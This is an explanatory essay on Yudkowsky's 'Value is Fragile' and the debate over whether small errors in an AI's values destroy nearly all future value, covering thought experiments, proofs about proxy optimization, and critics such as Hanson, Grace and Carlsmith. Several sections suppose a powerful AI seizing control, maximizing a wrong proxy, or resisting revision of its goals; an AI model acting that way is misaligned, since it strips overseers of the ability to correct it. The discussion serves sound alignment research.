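# Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" and the thesis that human value is complex

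## What does "Value is Fragile" claim, and how does Yudkowsky argue for it?

*Value is Fragile* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist of artificial intelligence. He published it on 29 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's central claim is that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals, so his claim leaves room for moral opinions to change.

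The essay comes near the end of Yudkowsky's posts for the blog. He picked its central statement because it relies on more of his earlier writing than any other he could name, and he estimates that a full defense would lead back through 75 percent of that writing. He offers three thought experiments, points to the earlier arguments and states his conclusion, without attempting the full defense. A reader who wants to judge the claim has to piece the case together from several essays, and even then the argument that a small error leads to a near-total loss of value is informal.

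The argument depends on a few terms. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. An expected utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a capable agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. Given a choice between ten paperclips for certain and a coin flip for thirty or none, it takes the coin flip, because the average is fifteen. It may also want steel and knowledge of physics, but only instrumentally.

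The orthogonality thesis, a name that came into use after the essay, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. People new to the paperclip example often object that a machine intelligent enough to turn a galaxy into paperclips would see that doing so is pointless. Yudkowsky has an imagined critic raise this objection by asking whether the machine wouldn't notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. But the machine's only standard for judging a rewrite is how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it stopped valuing them.

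### Three minds with something missing

The first thought experiment is a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, by which Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one highly optimized experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the best experience scores 100, the second best scores 99, and repeating an experience doesn't lower its score. Then every hour spent on anything but the best experience loses at least a point, so the best plan has no variety.

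The boredom example requires removing much more than "just this one thing". A mind that kept every other human value would presumably still value discovery, and nobody can discover the same thing twice. It would presumably also value friendship, which depends on a shared history. To replay one experience endlessly, the mind would have to lose every preference that depends on what came before.

In the second thought experiment, the mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about real things. It feels that it has made an important discovery, that it has helped a friend, and that its life is full of novelty, but none of this is true. Yudkowsky adds that the future would have been good if the mind had pursued both the feelings and the things they are about.

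The third case reverses the second. An optimizer has every human value except valuing subjective experience, so it keeps making genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not quite sure this is possible, and he admits that consciousness still confuses him. But he does not doubt that a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

### How much he claims

Yudkowsky's conclusion from these cases is narrower than its reputation suggests. He writes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would by itself leave the future worth nothing. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he adds. He doesn't say how many dimensions are essential in this way, and his claim allows that humanity could lose many other things with only a modest loss of value. Each of his examples also removes a dimension entirely, so none shows what happens when a value is present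 but somewhat too weak.

Why, then, does the central sentence demand a detailed inheritance of everything? Presumably because nobody knows in advance which losses are the fatal ones.

Yudkowsky introduces the claim by remarking that value is fragile as well as complicated, two ideas that are easy to confuse. Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures what humans value and no single simple principle generates it. Fragility of value is the claim that a future optimized for slightly wrong values can lose nearly all its worth. Value could be complex without being fragile. If it were the sum of a hundred independent goods, losing one would remove only about a hundredth of the total. The essay barely discusses whether a powerful AI is hard to align, meaning hard to give the goals its makers intended, which is a separate question.

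### Why other minds would not share our values

Yudkowsky's account of where human values come from relies on an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, from 13 November 2007. Natural selection favors only genes that leave more copies of themselves, but humans don't act as if that were their only goal. They invented condoms, for example, which let them have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky describes how creatures that wanted only to spread their genes would behave. They would have sex only to reproduce and give up candy the moment it harmed their reproductive prospects, and grandmothers would babysit until they became a net drain and then kill themselves.

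Yudkowsky's explanation is that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences. Sugar eaten in the fall becomes fat, which helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and bear young in summer. No early brain could follow that chain, but apples could taste good, and the animal only had to work out how to get more. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, the simpler change was for them to plan for the rewards they already had. Rebuilding the whole system around reproduction would have required a concept of genetic fitness, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. So humans came to value the means of reproduction as ends in themselves. In Yudkowsky's words, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire," including the love of one's children, the love of learning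 and a taste for novelty.

This is a good argument for complexity, since there is no reason to expect drives with separate histories to add up to anything simple. But it only partly supports fragility, and Yudkowsky uses the example of boredom to argue for the rest.

An agent facing options of unknown quality has to divide its time between trying new ones (exploration) and using the best it has found so far (exploitation). Trying a new option is worthwhile only while it might turn out to be better, and the chance of that usually shrinks as the agent learns. An efficient maximizer therefore explores for a while and then settles. Yudkowsky expects the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers to spend most of their time repeating the best alternative they have found. They value novelty only as a means of finding better options, whereas humans keep wanting some novelty even when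 it no longer helps them do that.

One commenter on the essay objected to this step by arguing that competing minds would face a constantly changing world, so exploration would remain useful and minds that disliked repetition would win. Another asked what "vast majority" measures, since selection makes some minds far more likely to exist than others. The second objection seems right, because the share of possible minds with a trait is not the probability that an actual mind will have it. The first depends on competition lasting, and Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull so far ahead that it would have no rivals. He and Hanson had debated that prospect at length in late 2008.

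The last part of the argument is that a mind missing a value would not restore it. A mind without boredom, for example, would judge a proposal to add boredom by its current values, and by those values the change would be a pure loss. Once a value is gone, Yudkowsky writes, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This holds only if that mind controls what happens next. Humans who could still change the system could want the value back and restore it.

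### The cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky opens the essay with an opponent who finds his view parochial. The opponent can easily imagine a galactic civilization of agents who are nothing like us but find great value in their own goals, and would happily leave the future to them. Yudkowsky has some sympathy for this, since he grew up on the same science fiction, in which provincial villains enslave aliens for not looking human. He has no problem with strange beings who pursue pleasures he could never understand, and writes that this is what the future looks like if things go right.

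Yudkowsky answers that the cosmopolitan is applying standards without noticing them. The alien worlds the cosmopolitan imagines all contain sentient beings who learn things, make choices, and lead enjoyable and varied lives. Hardly anyone asked to picture an alien future thinks of a nonsentient machine covering the universe in paperclips, and even the cosmopolitan would recoil from that. Welcoming many kinds of mind is itself a value, one that only some humans hold and that a paperclip maximizer lacks.

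Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to moral progress. When people abandon old moral rules, they do so by appealing to a higher standard they already hold. If that standard were also removed, the result would be change without improvement, which he calls "moral noise." He says this realization made him less ashamed of values that had seemed provincial.

All of this is persuasive about the cosmopolitan's psychology, but it does not show how often an unguided future would happen to meet the cosmopolitan's unspoken standards. For that, Yudkowsky has to rely on the argument about maximizers and exploration.

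### "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow"

If good things come about only because some mind values them, the first such mind needs explaining. Yudkowsky had addressed that question six months earlier, on 17 July 2008, in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue between someone who marvels at human love and someone who keeps answering that there is no mystery in it. The first speaker asks how a mindless universe could produce minds capable of love, and the second answers that natural selection produced them. But selection is a brutal contest between genes that can even drive a species to extinction.

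The marveling speaker then brings up harder and harder cases. If mothers love their children because the children carry their genes, why do they also love adopted children, and love them for their own sake? The other speaker replies that organisms carry out the adaptations they have and do not calculate their fitness. Friendship between non-relatives, on this account, comes from repeated dealings in which both sides gain by cooperating, and the most dangerous person in a tribe may be the one with the most allies. The marveling speaker then asks about people who die for a friend. The other speaker answers that humans can tell true friends from fair-weather ones, or try to, and give true friendship only to those who return it, so the capacity for real devotion wins stronger allies than pretense would.

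The dialogue then turns to Gandhi, where its answers are weaker. Humans argue about what people should do, and they bring to those arguments an inborn sense of fairness, some empathy and a liking for simple principles. These arguments can produce the rule that one should never hurt people. The questioner objects that such a story could explain any behavior. The objection is fair, and the reply is essentially that the alternative is magic. But the dialogue's argument requires only that some causal history produced Gandhi.

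A hidden designer would not help, because the designer's own liking for love would also need an explanation. The questioner then points out that humans, though not always nice, are much nicer than natural selection, the process that made them. Under natural selection, elephants starve when their teeth wear out, and nothing numbs the pain of a dying gazelle. The questioner asks how something so ugly produced anything so beautiful.

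The dialogue's central answer is that people who marvel that evolution produced love are using a standard that evolution gave them: "You marvel and you wonder at the fact that your values coincide with themselves." Similarly, the sound waves of a Bach fugue carry no label that marks them as beautiful, and the measure of their beauty exists only in human brains. The amazement makes sense only if one imagines a neutral observer outside the universe, a "ghost of perfect emptiness", who would also have preferred love to hate. No such observer exists. Arguing for beauty from first principles doesn't help either. For instance, the argument that beauty leads us to create new things instead of repeating old ones only appeals to a different human value.

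The questioner finally suggests that the arrival of love, if not a physical miracle, was a moral one, meaning something immensely surprising and wonderful on a moral level though not on a physical one. The other speaker agrees, but only from the point of view of the morality that love's arrival produced. Seen that way, it is no longer a coincidence but is still wonderful. Yudkowsky insists that this explanation doesn't lessen the wonder. He enjoys a flower no less for knowing that flowers evolved to attract bees and that humans may have come to like them because they grow on fertile land.

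The dialogue ends with a story in which love had to begin with something that was not love, much as life began with an accidental replicator some 3.85 billion years ago. Distant descendants may ask why they are able to love, and their parents will answer that beings who also loved made them that way. That chain leads back to a single planet with "lovers created by something that did not love". Nobody intended this, and Yudkowsky argues in the later essay that it will not happen again by itself and that the next minds will love only if somebody passes love on to them.

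### Hanson's objection

Hanson commented on "Value is Fragile" that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with "this his grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values become unlikely only in the stage after ours. The first answer makes our having good values look like a freak event, and the second leaves it unclear why our successors should lack them.

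Yudkowsky replied by pointing to the moral miracle. We call the winding path that led to our values fortunate, but we judge it by those same values. This explains away the supposed luck, since any species could look back on its own path with the same satisfaction. It does less to answer the other half of the question, which is how much the values of later minds would differ from ours.

Elsewhere in the thread he gave rough odds on that, comparing an evolved alien species with a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming.

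| Trait | Evolved aliens | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Humanlike boredom, with a desire for novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humor | Low | Low |

His reason for the first row is that natural selection produces learning by reward more easily than reasoning about consequences. For the second, he notes that nervous systems commonly grow used to a repeated stimulus, and that a species might turn this into a moral value, as humans have. These are guesses, but by his estimates the central sentence holds much better for machines than for "any Future". Aliens who evolved on their own would have inherited nothing from human morals, yet Yudkowsky gives them a high chance of pleasure and a middling chance of boredom, so a future they shaped might contain quite a lot of worth.

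Hanson still disagrees. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Hanson (2025) objects that their reasoning proves too much, because if training and selection reveal almost nothing about what a mind will later want, and joy is rare among possible minds, then our own remote descendants are as worthless a prospect as any AI. Hanson thinks joy is probably common. He also doubts that humans are much less pliable than machines, given how much culture changes them. The 2009 essay contains a possible answer, which is that descendants who revise their values by standards they inherited preserve a continuity with our values that a paperclip maximizer lacks. The strength of that answer depends on how much cultural change people approve after consideration, and they probably don't approve a good deal of it that way.

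### The hedonist's reply

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself, so hedonists reject Yudkowsky's conclusions about the first two thought experiments. On their view, variety is useful to humans because they tire of things. The mind in the first case never tires, so its billionth replay is as good as its first, and readers who find the prospect dreary are imagining their own boredom. The second mind has every feeling that makes a discovery or a love affair worth having, and it could never notice that the objects of those feelings are missing. Hedonists agree with Yudkowsky about the third case. They therefore accept only one of the fatal losses he claimed, and can think that value is simple but would still be easy to lose.

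Yudkowsky describes his second mind as having become "its own experience machine", a reference to the best-known argument against hedonism. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains to produce any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, and asked whether they would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, and took the refusal to show that something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how textbooks came to treat this as a decisive refutation of hedonism, but also points out that most people preferring reality does not prove that reality is valuable. This objection is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than for Nozick, because Yudkowsky means worth by human standards, and human preferences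 are direct evidence of those standards.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people prefer reality by reversing the scenario. He told participants that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to unplug. People who care about reality should want to leave, while those who merely dislike giving up the life they know, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias, should want to stay. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version of the scenario had 24 students. In one version the real life outside was a cell in a maximum security prison, and in another it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. A neutral version left it undescribed, and a second neutral version added that it was nothing like the life they had known.

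In De Brigard's study, 87 percent of participants chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison, 50 percent when it was in Monaco, and 59 percent in the second neutral version. The encyclopedia article cites only the prison result, as 13 percent choosing reality, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was, since those 13 percent were three people out of 24 who preferred a real prison. The other versions are a better test, but with only 24 people, an even split is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. De Brigard also never asked his participants Nozick's original question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put it to his own students, and 84 percent of them chose reality. Even allowing for the difference between the samples, the contrast is large enough that habit must account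 for part of Nozick's result. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusal to plug in.

Yudkowsky's second thought experiment compares good feelings with real objects to the same feelings without them. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a similar comparison by asking 81 people to choose for a stranger between a real life and an equally happy simulated one. Seventy-three chose the real life. The survey had no "no difference" option, which is a serious flaw according to the encyclopedia, though only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. People therefore seem to care about reality when choosing it involves no loss of happiness.

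People may not care about reality as much as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Rowland interprets De Brigard's results as a sign that many people value reality but value pleasure more. People might judge differently if everyone were in a simulation and nobody was doing anything real. But half of the students who had to choose between keeping a simulated life and having a real fortune in Monaco kept the simulated life, and it is hard to believe they thought it was worth almost nothing.

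## Why would a small error in values cost nearly all the value?

Each thought experiment in *Value is Fragile* removes one value and keeps the rest. Yudkowsky later stated the general claim more carefully in *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He divided the claim into three propositions. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that what people want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce those facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction to an AI would happen to produce a good world either. The third is fragility.

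Intrinsic complexity and incompressibility are nearly the same claim, and the step from a small error to a near-total loss depends on fragility.

### Complexity and compression

To make it plausible that human value is complex, Yudkowsky uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to want for their own sake. It includes life and health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, fairness, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. Some of these look like means to others. Freedom tends to make people happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness and had little power might give people more freedom. But the happiest world a very powerful agent could build would be a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no use for freedom. Yudkowsky thinks most attempts to reduce one item on the list to another fail in this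 way, once somebody looks for a better means to the second. A hedonist can accept the example and conclude that freedom never mattered in itself, so the list is evidence only for people who think a world of such brains is missing something.

His argument against clever reductions in general comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A byte is eight bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 bytes. There are fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, and each produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹, or about 600 billion trillion, can be shortened by even ten bytes. (Yudkowsky gives the far weaker figure of one in 1,024, which is roughly right for a saving of ten bits.)

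This argument sets a presumption against any particular formula for value, but it doesn't prove anything about value. It is about strings picked at random, and human values didn't arise that way. The first million digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program prints them. To apply the argument to value, we need a reason to think value is more like a random string than like pi. The best reason available is Yudkowsky's story of many separately evolved drives.

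Because natural selection is itself a simple process, Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly short program might pick out human value by rerunning evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. He limits his claim to methods that people could and should use, which excludes this one because it would need absurd amounts of computing power and would mistreat the minds it created. The claim also excludes indirect methods, such as having an AI learn what people want by observing and asking them.

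Yudkowsky argues that the complexity of human value matters for AI because factual reasoning, unlike value, has a simple core. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, but those brains could also discover general relativity because the same few principles of weighing evidence apply to both. If value has no such core, an AI that gives good answers to a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

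### What counts as small

Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with only 950 of those bytes may create 0 percent of the value rather than 95 percent. In his example, the missing bytes are the ones that require a conscious observer.

But bytes are a poor measure of how wrong a specification is. Fifty bytes could hold the requirement of consciousness or a mild preference about wallpaper. A more useful measure compares the scores that two utility functions give to the same outcome. Let V be true value and let U be the proxy that an AI maximizes, and suppose that U and V differ by at most ε on every possible outcome. If x is the best outcome according to U and y is the best according to V, then

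V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the closeness of U and V, and the middle step holds because x maximizes U. So the outcome the AI ranks highest is worse than the best one by at most 2ε, however intelligent or powerful the AI is. The post *On the fragility of values* makes the same point by adding an error term between 0 and 1 to a correct utility function, which lowers the value of the chosen outcome by at most one unit.

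Leaving out a whole dimension of value is not a small error in this sense. The post describes a utility function with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, in which the total value equals the value of the lowest component. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI has no reason to raise it above zero, so the total is zero. The functions with and without autonomy look almost identical on the page, but they give that world vastly different values.

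How much value an omission loses depends on how the goods combine. Suppose an AI can divide 3 units of resources among three goods, a, b and c. The best division is one unit each, whether V is the product a×b×c or the sum √a+√b+√c. If the proxy ignores c, the AI divides everything equally between a and b. The last row of the table shows a milder error, where the proxy a×b×√c counts c but gives it too little weight.

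| True value V | Error in the proxy | Division (a, b, c) | Best possible V | V achieved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a×b×c | ignores c | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| √a+√b+√c | ignores c | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 2.45 | 82% |
| a×b×c | underweights c | 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 | 1 | 0.86 | 86% |

With a hundred goods, forgetting one would still ruin the product but would reduce the sum of square roots by only half a percent. Both formulas are very short, so fragility requires only that some goods can't make up for the lack of others, not that value is complex. Consciousness is the best candidate for an irreplaceable good, since even hedonists agree with Yudkowsky that it is essential. The case for boredom is weaker. The last row suggests that making even an essential value somewhat too weak needn't ruin the outcome.

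### A theorem about leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about omissions. In their model, the world has several attributes that a person cares about, but a robot's proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but each one uses up limited resources and has a minimum level. The robot changes the world gradually to make the proxy as high as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still lower one and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

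Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that that final state need not be bad. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is unlimited, meaning that the robot will eventually drive the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low. First, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Second, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, roughly, when each further unit of a good adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires.

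The theorem doesn't cover the square-root example, because the goods there can't fall below zero, and reducing one to zero doesn't do much damage. It fits things that can go very badly wrong, such as freedom from pain, better than goods whose worst case is absence. The assumption that everything competes for resources also matters. A reader of *On the fragility of values* remarked that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. A forgotten good could also survive as a by-product, though a powerful optimizer would keep it only until it found a more efficient way to achieve its goal.

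Two changes to the model can prevent the loss. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the attributes. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

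### The dispute over conditions

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, also focused on correction when she raised doubts in 2019. She agreed that an imperfect AI that suddenly took over the world would be a big problem, but it wasn't obvious to her that this would remove all value. If AI gains influence gradually, she argued, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct it compared with how fast its influence grows. Corporations and political processes already pull the world away from broad human values, while laws and social pressure pull it back. Grace considered the balance between these forces an empirical question that hardly anyone had analyzed.

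She also thought the usual examples were unrepresentative. She compared leaving consciousness out of a written description of value to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face. She expected a system that learned from examples to make milder mistakes.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that there is no agreed measure of distance between value systems. Two specifications that seem close to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of closeness. A machine might learn it, but he doubted that anyone could check that it had. Wentworth is right that "slightly wrong" means little until somebody chooses a measure, and the answer depends on which one they choose. Value is robust if error is measured by the largest disagreement over any outcome, but it can be extremely fragile if error is measured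 by the number of bytes missing from the specification.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, described fragility as how much the worth of the outcome changes when the values of those in control change, which depends on the starting point and how events unfold from there. The same flawed values could ruin the future in a maximizer that seizes control but do little harm in a system that people keep correcting. Two people may therefore agree about how wrong an AI's values are and still disagree about fragility, because they expect different events to follow.

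Turner also filled a gap in Yudkowsky's central sentence, which doesn't show why a future would be worthless just because nobody optimizes it for human values. Turner suggested that a decent world takes resources, and an agent with almost any other purpose would do better to use them for something else. This is plausible for an agent that always wants more resources, but one satisfied with a small share could leave plenty for everyone else.

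### Extremal Goodhart and other people

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the version called extremal Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with true value in ordinary cases but not under extreme optimization. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), calls this the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A weak optimizer chooses among familiar options, where the correlation holds, but a powerful one searches a far larger space. If the correlation breaks down there, a top score on the proxy is no evidence of true value, and the winning outcome should be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless.

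This explains how fragility can coexist with the 2ε bound. The bound requires the proxy to be close to true value on every outcome, but people can check this only on outcomes they can examine. For example, when researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they tend to get noise, even though the classifier works well on photographs. As Carlsmith says, the argument is not conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

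Carlsmith then asks what the argument implies about people. Humans also differ in their values, and there is no obvious point at which a difference becomes too small for the argument to apply. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, get along well with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty one. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If extremal Goodhart applied to all these differences, nearly everyone would be a paperclip maximizer to everyone else. A person who took it completely seriously could not even trust their future self,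 whose values might change after reading a book.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips if they controlled the future. But then anyone who uses the argument only against AI has to explain why it doesn't also apply to humans. Humans do share genes, bodies and upbringings that an AI lacks, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep the proxy from diverging from true value at the extremes.

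One reply is that people might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Small differences in their present opinions would then do no harm, even if small differences in their final values would. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt it in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot must still be near each other after ten meters, but there is no reason to expect that after a hundred miles. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their final goals more directly, that agreement should shrink.

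Milder optimization might avoid the extremes. If an agent only wanted to do well by its values, and didn't try to gain the last fraction of a percent of possible value, it might stay within the range where agents with similar values would still make similar choices. In a later essay, Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but points to its limits. Mild pursuit of paperclips still produces almost nothing that humans want, so mildness helps only when the agent's values are already fairly close to human ones. It also isn't clear why a powerful agent would hold back, since a less optimized world is worse by its own standards. And researchers have only begun to work out how to build an agent that would hold back.

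A third hope is that power stays divided. Humans with different values can live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power keep any one person from controlling everything. Carlsmith thinks much of the alignment problem is about this balance of power. But a world shared among maximizers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks contains no more of what humans value than a world with paperclips alone. Divided power protects people who hold some of it or who share values with someone who does. Advanced AI could also upset the balance that protects people now.

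Of the three, divided power has the best record among humans, but that record comes from a world in which no party was vastly more capable than the rest.

### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a different kind of fragility in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They ask how much of the best achievable value a future would have if humanity survived but nobody seriously tried to bring about the best outcome. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, which is roughly the best humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well.

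Their simplest model treats the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is still 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If that top score stands for the best feasible future, only about 1.5 percent of futures are mostly great. This result depends on the assumption that serious failures are common. If every factor were at least 0.9, the product of five would be at least 0.59.

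Moorhouse and MacAskill think that small errors in values can remove nearly all of a future's potential value, and that people may not notice these errors. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives in a peaceful, abundant world. Its people might still mistreat digital minds or misunderstand what makes a life go well, or their civilization might be far too small. By their definition, a future has less than half the value of the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than getting that future for certain. A future with a tiny share of the best achievable value could therefore be wonderful by present standards. This claim is much weaker than Yudkowsky's, since he expected futures that contained almost nothing of worth.

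Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures count as mostly great on it, and "easygoing" if many do. Total utilitarianism, on which the best world is the one with the most well-being overall, is very fussy. On this view, a mostly great future requires civilization to use most of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, and to use them for almost exactly the right thing. They argue that most views on which value levels off as resources grow are fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to the resources used.

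If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, whether a small error costs nearly all the value depends on how a view combines good and bad things. If the view counts them separately, a future can reach the ceiling for good things and still lose heavily on the bad ones. On one natural version, devoting as little as one part in 10²² of all resources to bad things keeps a future from being mostly great. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling can be easygoing, but it has strange implications. If a million galaxies of horrors were exactly balanced by galaxies of good things, adding one happy solar system could lift the future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

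These arguments count against easygoing views but don't refute them. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave out views on which some futures can't be compared, and a person may find the strange implications of an easygoing view easier to accept than one that requires billions of galaxies.

A narrow target can also be a likely outcome. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, as Forethought's essay points out, yet airplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Very few genomes produce working wings, but natural selection has produced them more than once. The chance of hitting a target depends on whether something steers toward it and how well, and neither is settled by how narrow the target is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly great future is that some people aim at what is actually good and reach a compromise with everyone else. MacAskill once put the expected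 value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

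## What did the thesis do in the case for Friendly AI and in Superintelligence?

Anyone who wants a powerful AI to do good must first state what is good, or point to it, in a form a machine can use. Researchers call this problem value specification, and it is harder than specifying an engineering goal such as flight. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose goals reliably lead to good outcomes for humans. His case for working on it relies on the complexity of value at some points and on its fragility at others.

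Orthogonality establishes only that a capable AI need not be good. That would be a minor worry if goodness took a few lines of code, because programmers could write them. Arbital compares a good AI with one that wants only diamonds. If the good AI were scarcely harder to specify than the other, building it might not be especially hard, even though most possible AIs would still be bad. The complexity of value rules this out because there is a lot to specify, even if AIs have no natural hostility to niceness. Its fragility also rules out specifying most of what matters and accepting errors in the rest.

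### A wish and a burning building

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of complexity is his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to rewind time repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. Users can also set a separate rewind probability for each outcome. An outcome with ordinary probability p and rewind probability r has a final probability proportional to p(1 − r). If a fair coin has a 99 percent chance of a rewind on heads and a 1 percent chance on tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

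In the story, the pump's owner uses a wheelchair and can't enter a burning building to rescue his mother. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. So he holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the pump pick out the attached body, and makes a rewind less likely the farther that body gets from the center of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and treats any future in which someone presses it as extremely bad. As the owner reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and kills him. The designers meant the button to make the pump avoid outcomes its owner would regret, but killing the owner also prevents him from pressing it.

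If the owner forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He could forbid that too, but he would be listing his judgments of particular events one by one, and he has never stored them as a list. He rejects the explosion because he foresees that it would kill her. A complete set of exceptions would have to record his judgment of every possible course of events.

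Adding "alive" to the wish isn't enough either, because the wisher also cares whether she is burned or traumatized and whether she can see her family again. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can predict which values will matter along the path the device takes. A genie is safe only if it shares all the wisher's standards of judgment, and such a genie doesn't need to be told a wish.

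"Entire" is too strong. In a discussion under the essay, one reader asked for a long life and imagined a genie choosing between 200 years with a 20 percent chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 percent chance. The genie would find it hard to work out which the reader prefers, but a wrong choice would hardly matter. Turning the reader into a fungal colony would matter a great deal, but any genie that knew a little about people could tell that it was wrong. So the preferences that are hardest to specify may often be ones where an error does little harm. This suggests that a safe wish could leave out a good deal of morality, although it doesn't help with the pump, which has no information about people.

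### Would a weaker push have worked?

Another reader objected that the pump explodes the building only if its owner pushes too hard. People escape from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 10 percent chance of leaving alive within twenty minutes, a 5 percent chance of ending up outside but dead, and a one in a million chance of leaving by explosion. If the owner asks only that she be outside by then, and the pump leaves the relative odds of those outcomes unchanged, her chance of survival rises to about two-thirds and the explosion remains very unlikely. To make the explosion more likely than an ordinary rescue, the pump would have to favor it by a factor of more than 100,000. A setting that doubled an outcome's weight when the distance doubled would fall far short of that.

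The reader compared this to a quantilizer, a proposed AI that picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range instead of searching for the best one. On this view, only wishes for very improbable things are dangerous.

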